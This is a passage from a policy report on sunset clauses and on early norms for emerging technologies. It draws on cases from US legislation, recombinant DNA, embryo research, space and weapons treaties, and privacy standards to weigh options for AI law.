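Listokin admits that this inertia makes his assumption of a free return to the old policy too strong. Where policies are hard to reverse but still reversible, he thinks the advantage of an uncertain policy roughly disappears, and governments should give more weight to average results. In the example, that means choosing A. More broadly, he proposes making policies easier to reverse through sunset clauses, single-chamber legislatures, and courts that defer less to precedent.

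### What a sunset clause changes

If legislators do nothing, a law with a sunset clause ends instead of continuing. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that this difference matters a great deal because passing any law is so difficult. The idea is much older than the term. By the 1770s, most colonial legislatures in America had standing committees that reported on whether to renew temporary laws. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry favoured an expiry date for a tax on imports because otherwise the president or a single chamber could block its repeal.

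Gerry's argument applies to both repeal and renewal. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent four-in-five chance of judging correctly whether a law is worth having. All three must agree to repeal a permanent law or renew a temporary one.

| | Permanent law | Law with an expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping a good law | 99% | 51% |
| Chance of removing a weak law | 51% | 99% |

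If eight of ten early laws are weak, making all ten permanent would leave about four weak ones in force and lose almost no good ones. Expiry dates would remove nearly all the weak ones but also lose about one of the two good ones. With these figures, expiry dates are better unless losing a good law does more than four times as much harm as keeping a weak one. This threshold equals the ratio of weak laws to good ones, so expiry dates suit a portfolio whose designers expect most of its laws to fail. They are a poor default for laws that will probably work, or for a law whose absence could allow a catastrophe.

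Expiry dates may also produce better decisions. Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress can fund an army for only two years at a time, arguing that legislators would have to reconsider the army regularly and opponents could alert the public. Gersen adds that legislators can use what they've learned since the first vote, and thinks temporary laws especially suit newly recognised risks, where fear may distort the first response. But he also notes that legislators may pass a temporary law more readily and then examine it less closely at renewal. Interest groups also have to lobby again at each renewal, which gives legislators repeated chances to extract favours from them.

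### Whether expiry dates help opponents agree

An expiry date could make a disputed AI law easier to pass. Opponents know they will get a second chance to stop it, and supporters may expect a successful first period to win people over. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested whether ordinary people respond this way. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and it had no expiry date, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation.

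Expiry dates did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws and more confident that a future Congress would change a law that failed, but they did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal laws. If legislators behave the same way, frequent use of expiry dates would gradually make the law more conservative. That is a large assumption because legislators, unlike the participants, bargain with one another. The result may also depend on the two topics or on the politics of late 2019, when the survey took place. AI safety does not divide the American parties as neatly as health policy does, so the experiment is weak evidence about who would compromise on an AI law.

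Legislators also use expiry dates for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. The tax cuts Congress passed in 2017 were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years. Underhill and Ayres cite an estimate that they would have cost $2.2 trillion if some of them had not had expiry dates. Critics said at the time that a later Congress would probably extend the expiring cuts, and in 2025 Congress made most of those for individuals permanent. Anyone who counted sunset clauses as policy trials would include these cuts, although their supporters never intended to end them.

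### What happened when two laws expired

In 1994, Congress banned the manufacture of certain semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years. The ban exempted weapons that people already owned, and a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department concluded that renewing it would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best, perhaps too small to measure. The ban lapsed that September, which removed an apparently weak rule, but the evaluation does not seem to have decided the outcome. The Senate had voted to add a renewal to another bill, which then failed, and President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal. House leaders never held a vote on one, so the ban expired automatically.

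The USA Patriot Act of 2001 expanded government surveillance after the September 11 attacks. Sixteen of its powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension and intense debate, Congress renewed them in March 2006, making fourteen permanent. It kept extending the other two, one of which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014, a federal oversight board reported that it could not identify any counterterrorism investigation in which this collection had made a concrete difference. In 2015, with the power about to expire again, opponents won a law that ended the bulk collection. The remaining powers lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on another extension.

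Security agencies used the Patriot Act's powers every day and could tell Congress what they would lose, while the weapons ban had many supporters but no agency that depended on it. The public also did not learn about the bulk collection until 2013, so the earlier renewals took place without much of the evidence later used against the program. An expiry date on a power to test AI models would have the same weakness if the testers could not publish their results.

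### What sunset reviews have achieved

Many American states tried sunset laws after Colorado adopted one in 1976. Most of these laws applied to agencies rather than to individual rules. By the 1990s, several states had repealed them or replaced them with audits. According to an Archbridge Institute summary of recent research, the early sunset reviews probably cleared a backlog of low-value agencies. Later reviews became routine as agencies learned how to survive them.

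That research, *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), first appeared in an economics journal in 2025 and uses state data from 1963 to 2021. Earlier studies had found no improvement in efficiency and no difference in spending between states with more and fewer sunset provisions. Quandt and Jones compared changes in economic output in states that adopted sunset laws at different times with changes in states that had not adopted them. The summary gives an average gain in output per person of about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years, but the description published with the data gives 59.8%, or $14,000.

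Neither figure is believable as the effect of a sunset law. A gain of 27% in ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is more than American output per person usually grows in total. States that adopted sunset laws probably differed from the others in ways that also affected growth. The average effect was much smaller when Quandt and Jones excluded poorly matched states. When they compared each state with a weighted mix of other states, only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. Quandt, who recommends stronger sunset laws in the summary, is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a think tank, and Jones works for Vulcan Technologies, a private company.

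Even a reliable estimate of growth would not show which agencies the states had closed, or whether those were the weak ones. Scholars had often praised temporary laws as a tool for experiments, but with little evidence, so Bar‐Siman‐Tov (2018) studied how legislatures use them in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*. A more useful test for AI policy would be to record, for each expiring law, what an evaluation had found and whether legislators then renewed, changed or dropped it.

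The Archbridge summary recommends that legislators should have to vote to renew a rule that has a sunset clause. This is persuasive even without the growth figures, because a sunset clause has little effect if renewal is automatic. Congress often avoids deciding whether to renew spending programmes by continuing to fund them after their legal authority has expired. In 2024, it provided more than $500 billion in this way, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

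### Expiry dates in AI law

Utah offers the clearest completed example. Its 2024 AI statute created a state AI policy office and required some businesses to tell people when they were dealing with generative AI. The statute took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. In early 2025, legislators extended it to July 2027 and passed a separate bill narrowing the disclosure duty, so that members of licensed professions had to disclose only in high-risk conversations. This correction coincided with the deadline, but legislators had less than a year of experience to draw on. That was enough time to hear complaints about the duty but hardly enough to learn whether it had protected anyone.

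The European Union's AI Act has no general expiry date. It requires the European Commission to review the law at set intervals, but a rule that the Commission finds faulty stays in force until legislators agree to change it.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a more ambitious American plan, the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though not their use. The new federal duties to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the federal testing centre's powers would have expired after the same period.

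One advantage of giving all three parts the same end date is that, if Congress failed to act, the states would regain their powers when the federal duties ended. State laws that the act had overridden would presumably apply again. Critics still thought three years was too long. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum set by state law into a federal maximum while the technology was moving fast. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it would override state laws.

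Three years could be too short for the federal duties. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors for reviews every six months. If the testing centre needed a year to license the auditors, there would be time for only about four rounds before the duties expired. That might be enough to judge what audits cost and whether companies cooperate, but not whether audits prevent disasters, since serious incidents are probably too rare to compare reliably over that period. The centre would also have trouble recruiting experts because its powers might soon end, although the draft did offer higher pay and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

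In July, the same representatives introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override limited to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) pointed out that nothing tied the override to the federal duties, so if a court struck them down, the override would remain permanently. The override targeted the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so those states could have lost their own rules without gaining federal ones.

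The July bill used short expiry dates more carefully, for emergency powers. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. Short expiry dates suit a measure that is expensive for one company and based on urgent evidence. If the danger continues, one official can renew the order in time without needing both chambers of Congress to agree.

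### When a good rule lapses by neglect

A law can expire even when almost everyone wants to keep it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law. It lapsed on October 1, 2025, during a dispute over federal spending, and Congress restored it about six weeks later. In June 2026, DLA Piper noted that the law's protections would expire again at the end of September unless Congress acted. Roll Call attributed the lack of a long-term renewal partly to political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, which is a separate issue from whether companies should share information. The Great American AI Act would have extended the law to 2035, which would have prevented another lapse before then but removed most of the pressure to review the law.

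Neglect is most likely when a rule's benefits are spread thinly or hard to see. If an AI safety rule prevents an accident, there is no victim to ask Congress to renew it, while the companies that follow it know what it costs them. A rule may therefore look less necessary the better it works. Evaluations that counted near misses would reduce this problem.

Removing a measure too easily can have the same effect as a missed deadline. The government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks. The board existed under an executive order, without its own statute, and the government dissolved it by memo in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of American telecommunications companies. The Canary Institute contrasts it with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes under a statute and has lasted about sixty years. The cyber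 board was highly reversible, and the government ended it even though its earlier investigation of a breach at Microsoft had produced useful findings.

Listokin's example shows how much can be lost when good policies lapse. Suppose Policy B expires after three years unless renewed, a failed B is never renewed, and a successful B may be renewed permanently. Trying B is worth about $521 if a successful B is certain to be renewed, but less than keeping A if the chance of renewal is below about 80%. If a good rule must be renewed every three years, a 90% chance of renewal each time gives it only a 66% chance of surviving four renewals.

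A large portfolio would also strain the legislature's time. Twenty AI measures with three-year expiry dates would require nearly seven renewals a year, and legislators might renew them all in one vote or let several lapse. Reserving votes in the full legislature for expensive or intrusive measures and letting agencies review the small ones would help. When renewing a measure that had proved effective, legislators could also replace its expiry date with an ordinary review.

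An automatic extension of a few months would prevent a budget dispute from accidentally ending a measure that might prove valuable. Legislators would have to allow only one extension, or it would become the automatic renewal that made state sunset laws ineffective. Expiry could also depend on an evaluation, as in one version of the laws that Underhill and Ayres tested, so that a favourable result kept the law in force unless legislators voted to end it. Someone other than the affected companies or the agency running the measure would have to do the evaluation.

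Rules that protect against irreversible harm need different treatment. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 a year and has a 1% chance each year of preventing a loss of 5,000. A six-month lapse would save 2.5 and add 25 in expected losses. Supporters of firm limits would reasonably want such a rule to continue until legislators voted to remove it, even though this would make it harder to remove if the danger turned out not to exist.

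## Early norms for biology, space and weapons

Scientists and governments have often set norms for a technology before anyone knew what it would do. Some of those norms still guide behaviour decades later, while others were useless within a few years. This record bears on whether it is worth proposing AI norms now in the hope that they will still matter when more powerful systems arrive.

### What counts as lasting

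Four questions help to judge whether a norm lasted: did the people who needed to follow it accept it, did they comply, did violators face consequences, and did later rules build on it? A norm can succeed on some of these and fail on others. For example, a treaty may have a hundred members but no inspectors, and a norm that someone breaks may still become the basis of a stricter law.

Compliance is the hardest of these to interpret, because people also comply with norms that they have no wish to break. A ban on private armies on Mars would have a perfect record. In simplified form, someone has a reason to break a norm only if

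G > pL + R

where G is the gain from doing the forbidden thing, p is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss that follows, and R is the value of other people's restraint, which may end once one party defects. If G is close to zero, the norm holds even without enforcement, and its survival says little about whether early norms work. The informative cases are those in which G was large.

Famous examples also make early norms look more successful than they are. Suppose that 10 of 100 early norms last, and that historians remember half of the survivors but only one in 30 of the failures. They will then remember five survivors and three failures, which suggests a success rate of 63% when the true rate is 10%. This problem is unusually severe for the best-known example of a scientific norm, the 1975 Asilomar conference, which Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls a "near-mythic"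 event that people hold up as a model. The cases below include failures, but only ones that people remember, so the share that lasted can't be used to estimate how often early norms succeed.

### Asilomar and the rules that loosened

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that this could accidentally make a harmless laboratory bacterium infectious. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end the pause.

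They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions to match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The statement asked them to defer a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes. The organisers admitted that they were partly guessing, so they wanted protection to be strictest at first and to change as knowledge improved.

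The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned the statement into formal guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines at first bound only research that NIH supported, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). Other federal agencies soon imposed them on the scientists they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered going further, with bills ranging from licensing laboratories to a complete moratorium. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

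By 1978, NIH had concluded that its guidelines for recombinant DNA research were unnecessarily strict. The first revision was slow, taking effect two and a half years after the original. Fredrickson, the NIH director who had issued the guidelines, recalls the revision as a struggle in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Under the 1978 version, NIH could change the guidelines by publishing a proposal at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, after which the director would decide. Four more revisions followed in the next 40 months, including one that exempted most work with a weakened strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of all studies used.

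In 1981, David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, and a colleague proposed loosening the NIH guidelines further by making them voluntary and dropping all penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

This is one of the clearest examples of a government cutting back its own early rules. It helped that the scientists burdened by the rules had direct access to the committee and that one official could approve a change. If Congress had passed a licensing law in 1977, each of those revisions might have needed a new statute. The case is weaker evidence that the rules prevented harm, since the danger appears to have been smaller than the scientists feared.

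Biologists wanted to do these experiments, and companies expected to make money from them. But the norm allowed most of the work to continue, and compliance, which required safer bacteria, better equipment and some delay, became easier as the rules loosened. G in the inequality was therefore small. L was large because a university that ignored the rules could lose its federal grants.

The guidelines are still in force, but NIH plans to replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a draft policy that would cover natural disease-causing organisms as well as modified ones, reduce paperwork for low-risk research, and create a centre to analyse laboratory accidents and near misses. The policy would apply to all biomedical laboratory research at any institution that takes NIH money. It would still not bind companies that take none, a gap that Congress failed to close in the 1970s.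 NIH asked the public how to encourage such organisations to comply voluntarily.

### The embryo limit that nobody could break

The 14-day rule forbids scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An American government report suggested the limit in 1979, a year after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), but the United States never made it law. The limit became influential when a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984.

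*The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019) explains how the committee chose the 14-day limit. At about 14 days, the embryo forms the "primitive streak", the first visible sign of a body plan. Its nervous system has not begun to develop, and it can no longer split into twins. One medical college had suggested 17 days, and Warnock later conceded that the committee could just as well have picked a slightly higher or lower number. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

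Parliament took six years to act. Meanwhile, the Medical Research Council, a public funding body, set up a voluntary licensing authority that applied the limit, and scientists respected it. In 1985, a rival bill would have made all embryo research a crime. Some scholars think the scientists' voluntary compliance helped secure the more permissive law that Parliament passed in 1990. That law made it an offence to exceed 14 days and created a regulator to license research. Several other countries copied the limit, usually without a special regulator.

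For most of its existence, the rule required scientists to give up almost nothing. Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021), in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, note that until recently embryos survived in culture for only about a week. G was therefore close to zero for about 25 years after the 1990 law, and the rule's survival during those years is not evidence that it restrained anyone.

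The first real test of the 14-day rule came in 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for almost two weeks. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The law required the British team to stop, but the American team did so only out of respect for an international norm, which is better evidence of the rule's influence than all the earlier years of compliance.

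Pressure to change the rule followed quickly. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities. Clark and colleagues explain that national bodies were meant to hold public discussions first, and that each project would need a special review where the law and public opinion allowed the research. In 2024, the British regulator recommended a 28-day limit, which BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* describes as a maximum that scientists would have to apply for case by case. In December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, recommended 30 days, but the legal limit is still 14.

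The main benefit of having set the limit early is probably that people who want a longer one are asking for permission before exceeding the current one. When the technique arrived, scientists and regulators already had a limit, an institution to enforce it and an expectation that any change would involve the public. If they had waited until 2016 to choose a limit, laboratories that could already go further would have had a stake in the decision.

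The rule's designers also could not foresee that scientists would learn to build embryo-like structures from stem cells. Clark and colleagues point out that counting days from fertilisation makes little sense for structures made without it. In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported that the structures fall outside British regulation, and that Australia's decision to treat them much like embryos has effectively halted the research there. The training-compute threshold has a similar weakness, because reasoning models gain ability in a way it does not measure.

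### The gene-editing call and its breach

In December 2015, the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on human gene editing. CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, had been available for about three years. The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research, including research on early embryos. But it called it irresponsible to use heritable editing, which passes changes on to later generations, in patients until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate.

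Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had met neither condition. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* adds that he did not adequately report the unintended effects of his edits, and that parents have other ways to protect a child from HIV.

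The 14-day limit and the 2015 call both came from respected scientific bodies and concerned human embryos. The limit is a number that anyone can check, and in Britain a regulator issues licences. The 2015 call had two open-ended conditions, and nobody had the job of deciding when scientists had met them. It also depended on good faith, since *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of “Othering”* notes that it was not legally binding and had no international framework behind it. Scientists also had more to gain by ignoring the call. He Jiankui could hope for worldwide fame as the first to create gene-edited babies, while a laboratory that kept an embryo alive for a fifteenth day would have gained one more day of data.

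Better detection might have helped. According to *Making sense of it all*, many members of the international research community knew of He's intentions. They had no agreed place to report them and no authority abroad to stop him. An AI norm that relies on researchers' good behaviour would need a reporting channel, which is one argument for the whistleblower protections that Winter and Bullock propose.

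The norm survived the breach. The next summit opened in Hong Kong just after the news broke, and its organisers condemned the experiment in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), though they also thought it was time to define a responsible path towards future trials. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China then made it a specific crime to implant edited human embryos. In 2021, the ISSCR moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted", which some critics cited in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* saw as preparing the way for heritable editing. The call failed to prevent the first case, but it gave scientists and governments a standard by which to condemn it. That is of limited use when the harm is irreversible,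 as it is for the edited children, who will carry the changes for life.

### Two treaties for space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 came ten years after the first satellite and two years before the first Moon landing. It bars states from claiming territory in space or putting nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. It also makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space. More than 110 states have joined, including every major space power.

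The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries that mattered most at the time, to give up little. Both already had missiles that could reach the other's cities in about half an hour. A bomb in orbit would have been more expensive, harder to control and useful only when it passed over the right place. An American high-altitude nuclear test in 1962 had also damaged several satellites, which showed that nuclear explosions in space could hurt everyone who used it, including both of them.

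The treaty has no inspectors for objects in orbit, and the Soviet Union came close to violating it. From the late 1960s it deployed a missile that could send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. American officials chose not to call this a violation. The treaty may now face a more serious test, because in 2024 the US government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied it, but vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

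Between 1968 and 1975, states concluded three more agreements that added detail to the treaty's general principles on rescuing astronauts, paying for damage and registering spacecraft. The fourth attempt, the Moon Agreement of 1979, failed. It declared the Moon's natural resources the "common heritage of mankind" and committed its members to creating an international system for managing them once mining was about to become feasible. That system would share the benefits fairly, with special attention to poorer countries.

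The Moon Agreement came into force in 1984, after only five ratifications. It still has fewer than 20 members, and none of the countries that have landed a spacecraft safely on the Moon has ratified it. It is a good example of a fallow norm, which states have formally adopted but few have ratified, used or obeyed. States have since moved in another direction. A 2015 American law allows companies to own what they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Saudi Arabia withdrew from the agreement in 2024.

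The Outer Space Treaty required states to give up specific things that they did not much want, while the Moon Agreement required them to promise to follow rules that nobody had written, on a resource that might one day be very valuable. American space enthusiasts and companies lobbied against the Moon Agreement for that reason, and the Senate never voted on it. Early timing cannot explain why the Moon Agreement fared worse, since it was, if anything, earlier relative to its technology. Nobody has mined the Moon even now. Immediate temptation cannot explain it either, since a government that joined would have given up nothing for decades.

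Leaving the difficult details of an AI treaty for later can help diplomats agree on a text, but it can also make the eventual burden of joining look unlimited to the countries whose membership matters most.

### Three limits on weapons

In 1899, governments at a peace conference in The Hague agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". At the time, balloons drifted with the wind, and nobody had flown a powered aeroplane. The conference first considered a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded delegates to limit it to five years. He argued that balloons were then too inaccurate to be of much use, but that better aircraft might one day strike precisely enough to shorten battles and save lives.

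Crozier argued for waiting before making a permanent commitment, and an expiry date seemed a sensible way to do that. But the declaration lapsed in 1905, less than two years after the Wright brothers' first flight. A second conference renewed it in 1907, this time until the end of a third. By then several powers were building airships, and France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan declined to sign. Britain, which had stayed out in 1899, joined in 1907, but the declaration applied only to wars in which every participant had accepted it. In 1911, an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, and in the First World War both sides bombed cities. The war also prevented the third conference, so the renewed ban has technically never expired for the states that ratified it, although no air force treats it as binding.

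Two later limits did better, although both also dealt with weapons that armies could build. One banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and the other, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), aimed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

| | Balloon declaration | Blinding-laser ban | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 1899, renewed in 1907 | 1995, in force from 1998 | 1968, in force from 1970 |
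| Term | Five years, then until a third conference | No fixed term | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 |
| Who had to comply | States fighting other members | All members, now more than 100 | All members, now about 190 |
| Cost of complying | Very small in 1899, large by 1914 | Small, since armies kept other lasers | Large for states able to build a bomb |
| Enforcement | None | No inspections | Inspections, export controls and sanctions |
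| Status | A dead letter | In force and generally respected | In force, with four nuclear-armed states outside |

Governments banned blinding lasers shortly before a ban would have become harder to adopt. In 1995, the United States was developing a portable laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising another. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned against such weapons, arguing that deliberately blinding soldiers was especially cruel. The Pentagon changed its policy that September and cancelled its laser soon afterwards, and governments adopted the ban in October.

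Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. It allows lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, even if they sometimes blind people accidentally, and devices that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Soldiers also had little need for blinding lasers, since they can usually shoot an enemy they can see well enough to blind. Public revulsion probably mattered too, because the Pentagon abandoned a programme it had already paid to develop. But this precedent would be much harder to follow for a weapon that wins wars.

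Nuclear weapons are such a case, or can at least keep a country from losing a war. The NPT recognises five nuclear powers, which had all tested a bomb before 1967, and commits all other members never to acquire one. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology, a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament and, probably most important, some assurance that their neighbours will not build a bomb either.

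The United States and the Soviet Union originally planned a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy, West Germany and other industrial countries objected to permanently giving up the option of building a bomb, so the final text set a term of 25 years. West Germany, Italy and Japan, all of which could have built one, ratified the treaty in the mid-1970s. The end date seems to have helped governments accept the treaty, although Underhill and Ayres found little evidence that expiry dates make voters more willing to accept a disputed law.

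The two fixed terms worked differently. When the balloon declaration expired, each state had to decide afresh whether to sign a new one. The NPT instead required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority decision would bind every party, and the text did not include the option of letting the treaty end. In May 1995, the conference extended it indefinitely without a vote.

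States without nuclear weapons used the deadline to win concessions, including a promise to complete a nuclear test-ban treaty by 1996 and a stronger process for reviewing progress every five years. Governments finished the treaty on time, but it has never come into force. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. Critics of the 1995 decision think the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best way to pressure the nuclear powers. Its defenders reply that a country deciding whether to forgo a bomb needs to know that its neighbours' promises will not expire.

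Most members have complied with the treaty, but not all. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, which led inspectors to seek wider powers in the 1990s. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Even so, there are only nine nuclear powers today, whereas President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty does not fully explain this, because American and Soviet protection gave many countries less reason to build a bomb, and building one is difficult and expensive. But some countries that had started programmes, such as Sweden, gave them up, and South Africa dismantled its finished weapons before joining in 1991.

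### Whether early timing mattered

Acting early helped in some of these cases. Warnock's committee chose its limit when no laboratory could reach it, and the Outer Space Treaty banned orbiting bombs before any military service had built its plans around them. In both cases, no organised group yet wanted to break the norm. The gene-editing call came when the tool was already cheap and widely available, so it had to restrain ambitious people from the start.

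But the balloon declaration was also early, and it failed as soon as aircraft became useful. Early timing makes agreement easier because G is still low, but it does not keep G low, so an early norm needs some other support by the time G rises. The balloon declaration had no enforcement, so pL was close to zero. R was also close to zero, because once the main powers had refused to renew the declaration, a state that complied could not expect its rivals to do the same.

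The recombinant-DNA guidelines and the NPT mostly held, although many people wanted what they restricted. NIH could withhold grants that laboratories needed, and the countries that exported reactors and nuclear fuel could refuse to supply a state that would not accept inspections. Both norms also benefited those who complied. Laboratories could still do most of their research, and states got help with nuclear power and a safer region.

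The NPT also shows that a limit can be useful even after some countries have passed it. Governments agreed to the treaty 23 years after the first use of nuclear weapons. Five countries already had them by then, but dozens more that might have followed did not. An AI limit could likewise be useful after the leading developers have passed it, if most other developers have not and if they depend on the leaders or their governments for something hard to get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

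## Early norms for personal data and the internet

The norms for biology, space and weapons mostly bound scientists and governments. Most AI norms would have to bind private companies, so the early rules for personal data and the internet are a closer comparison. Companies followed some of these rules and ignored others, and some are now abandoning one that the industry respected for decades.

### Principles that lay ready for legislators

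In 1972, the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) set up a committee, chaired by the computer scientist Willis Ware, to study computerised records about people. Its July 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a Code of Fair Information Practices with five principles, which EPIC's *The Code of Fair Information Practices* reproduces. Under the code, nobody should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to see what is recorded about them, correct it, and stop an organisation from using it for a new purpose without their consent. Organisations should keep their data reliable and guard against misuse.

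The report is a good example of a proposal that was ready when a policy window opened. Gellman (2014) observes in *Willis Ware's Lasting Contribution to Privacy* that most committee reports are ignored because they arrive too late or offer nothing new. This one arrived during the Watergate scandal, which made Congress eager to limit what the government could do with its files. Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, 17 months after the report. The legislative history *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* calls the report one of the more significant influences on the Act and traces the report's principles into its provisions one by one.

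The committee had wanted the code to cover all automated systems of personal data, but the Act covers only federal agencies. The principles remained voluntary for companies. Control Data, a computer manufacturer, publicly endorsed all five, according to Creative Computing (1976).

In 1980, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines with eight similar principles. They were not binding, but they gave a common starting point to governments, which worried that conflicting national laws would obstruct data flows across borders. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles* notes that the OECD revised its guidelines in 2013 without changing the eight principles. The European Union made similar principles compulsory in a 1995 directive and again in the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and allows fines of up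 to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The United States has put these principles into many separate laws instead of one general federal law.

The American committee may have made less difference than its fame suggests. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, a British committee proposed principles in 1972, and Sweden passed a national law in 1973. If several groups reached similar ideas within about three years, later legislators would probably have arrived at similar principles without the American report.

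The principles have also been more durable than effective. In *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, Cate (2006) finds them substantially inadequate, at least as governments have applied them. In practice, they often amount to a long privacy notice and a button to accept it. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site they visited.

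### Two standards that depended on other people

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, completed the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002 so that software could read those policies instead. Cranor (2002), one of P3P's designers, describes how it worked in *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities*. A website published its privacy policy in a standard code, which the visitor's browser fetched and compared with the visitor's preferences. The browser could then block cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise people. McGeveran explained in the NYU Law Review that many web businesses hoped P3P would leave little need for privacy law.

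P3P depended on websites to publish its codes and on browser makers to support them, and neither gained much by going first. Cranor, Egelman and colleagues found P3P on only 10% of the sites returned by typical searches and 21% of those returned by shopping searches (*P3P Deployment on Websites*). Safari, Chrome and Firefox never adopted it, according to IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010). Work on P3P stopped in 2007, and W3C's lawyer, Rigo Wenning, told Out-Law News that the big failure was that "we did not manage to convince the browsers".

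Microsoft's Internet Explorer did use a short form of the code, and by default it blocked some cookies from sites that had none. This gave sites a reason to publish a code, but not to make it accurate. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) checked the short codes of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. Some errors let through cookies that the browser would otherwise have blocked. Google's code was a sentence stating that it was not a P3P policy. Internet Explorer ignored words it did not recognise, so it accepted the cookies.

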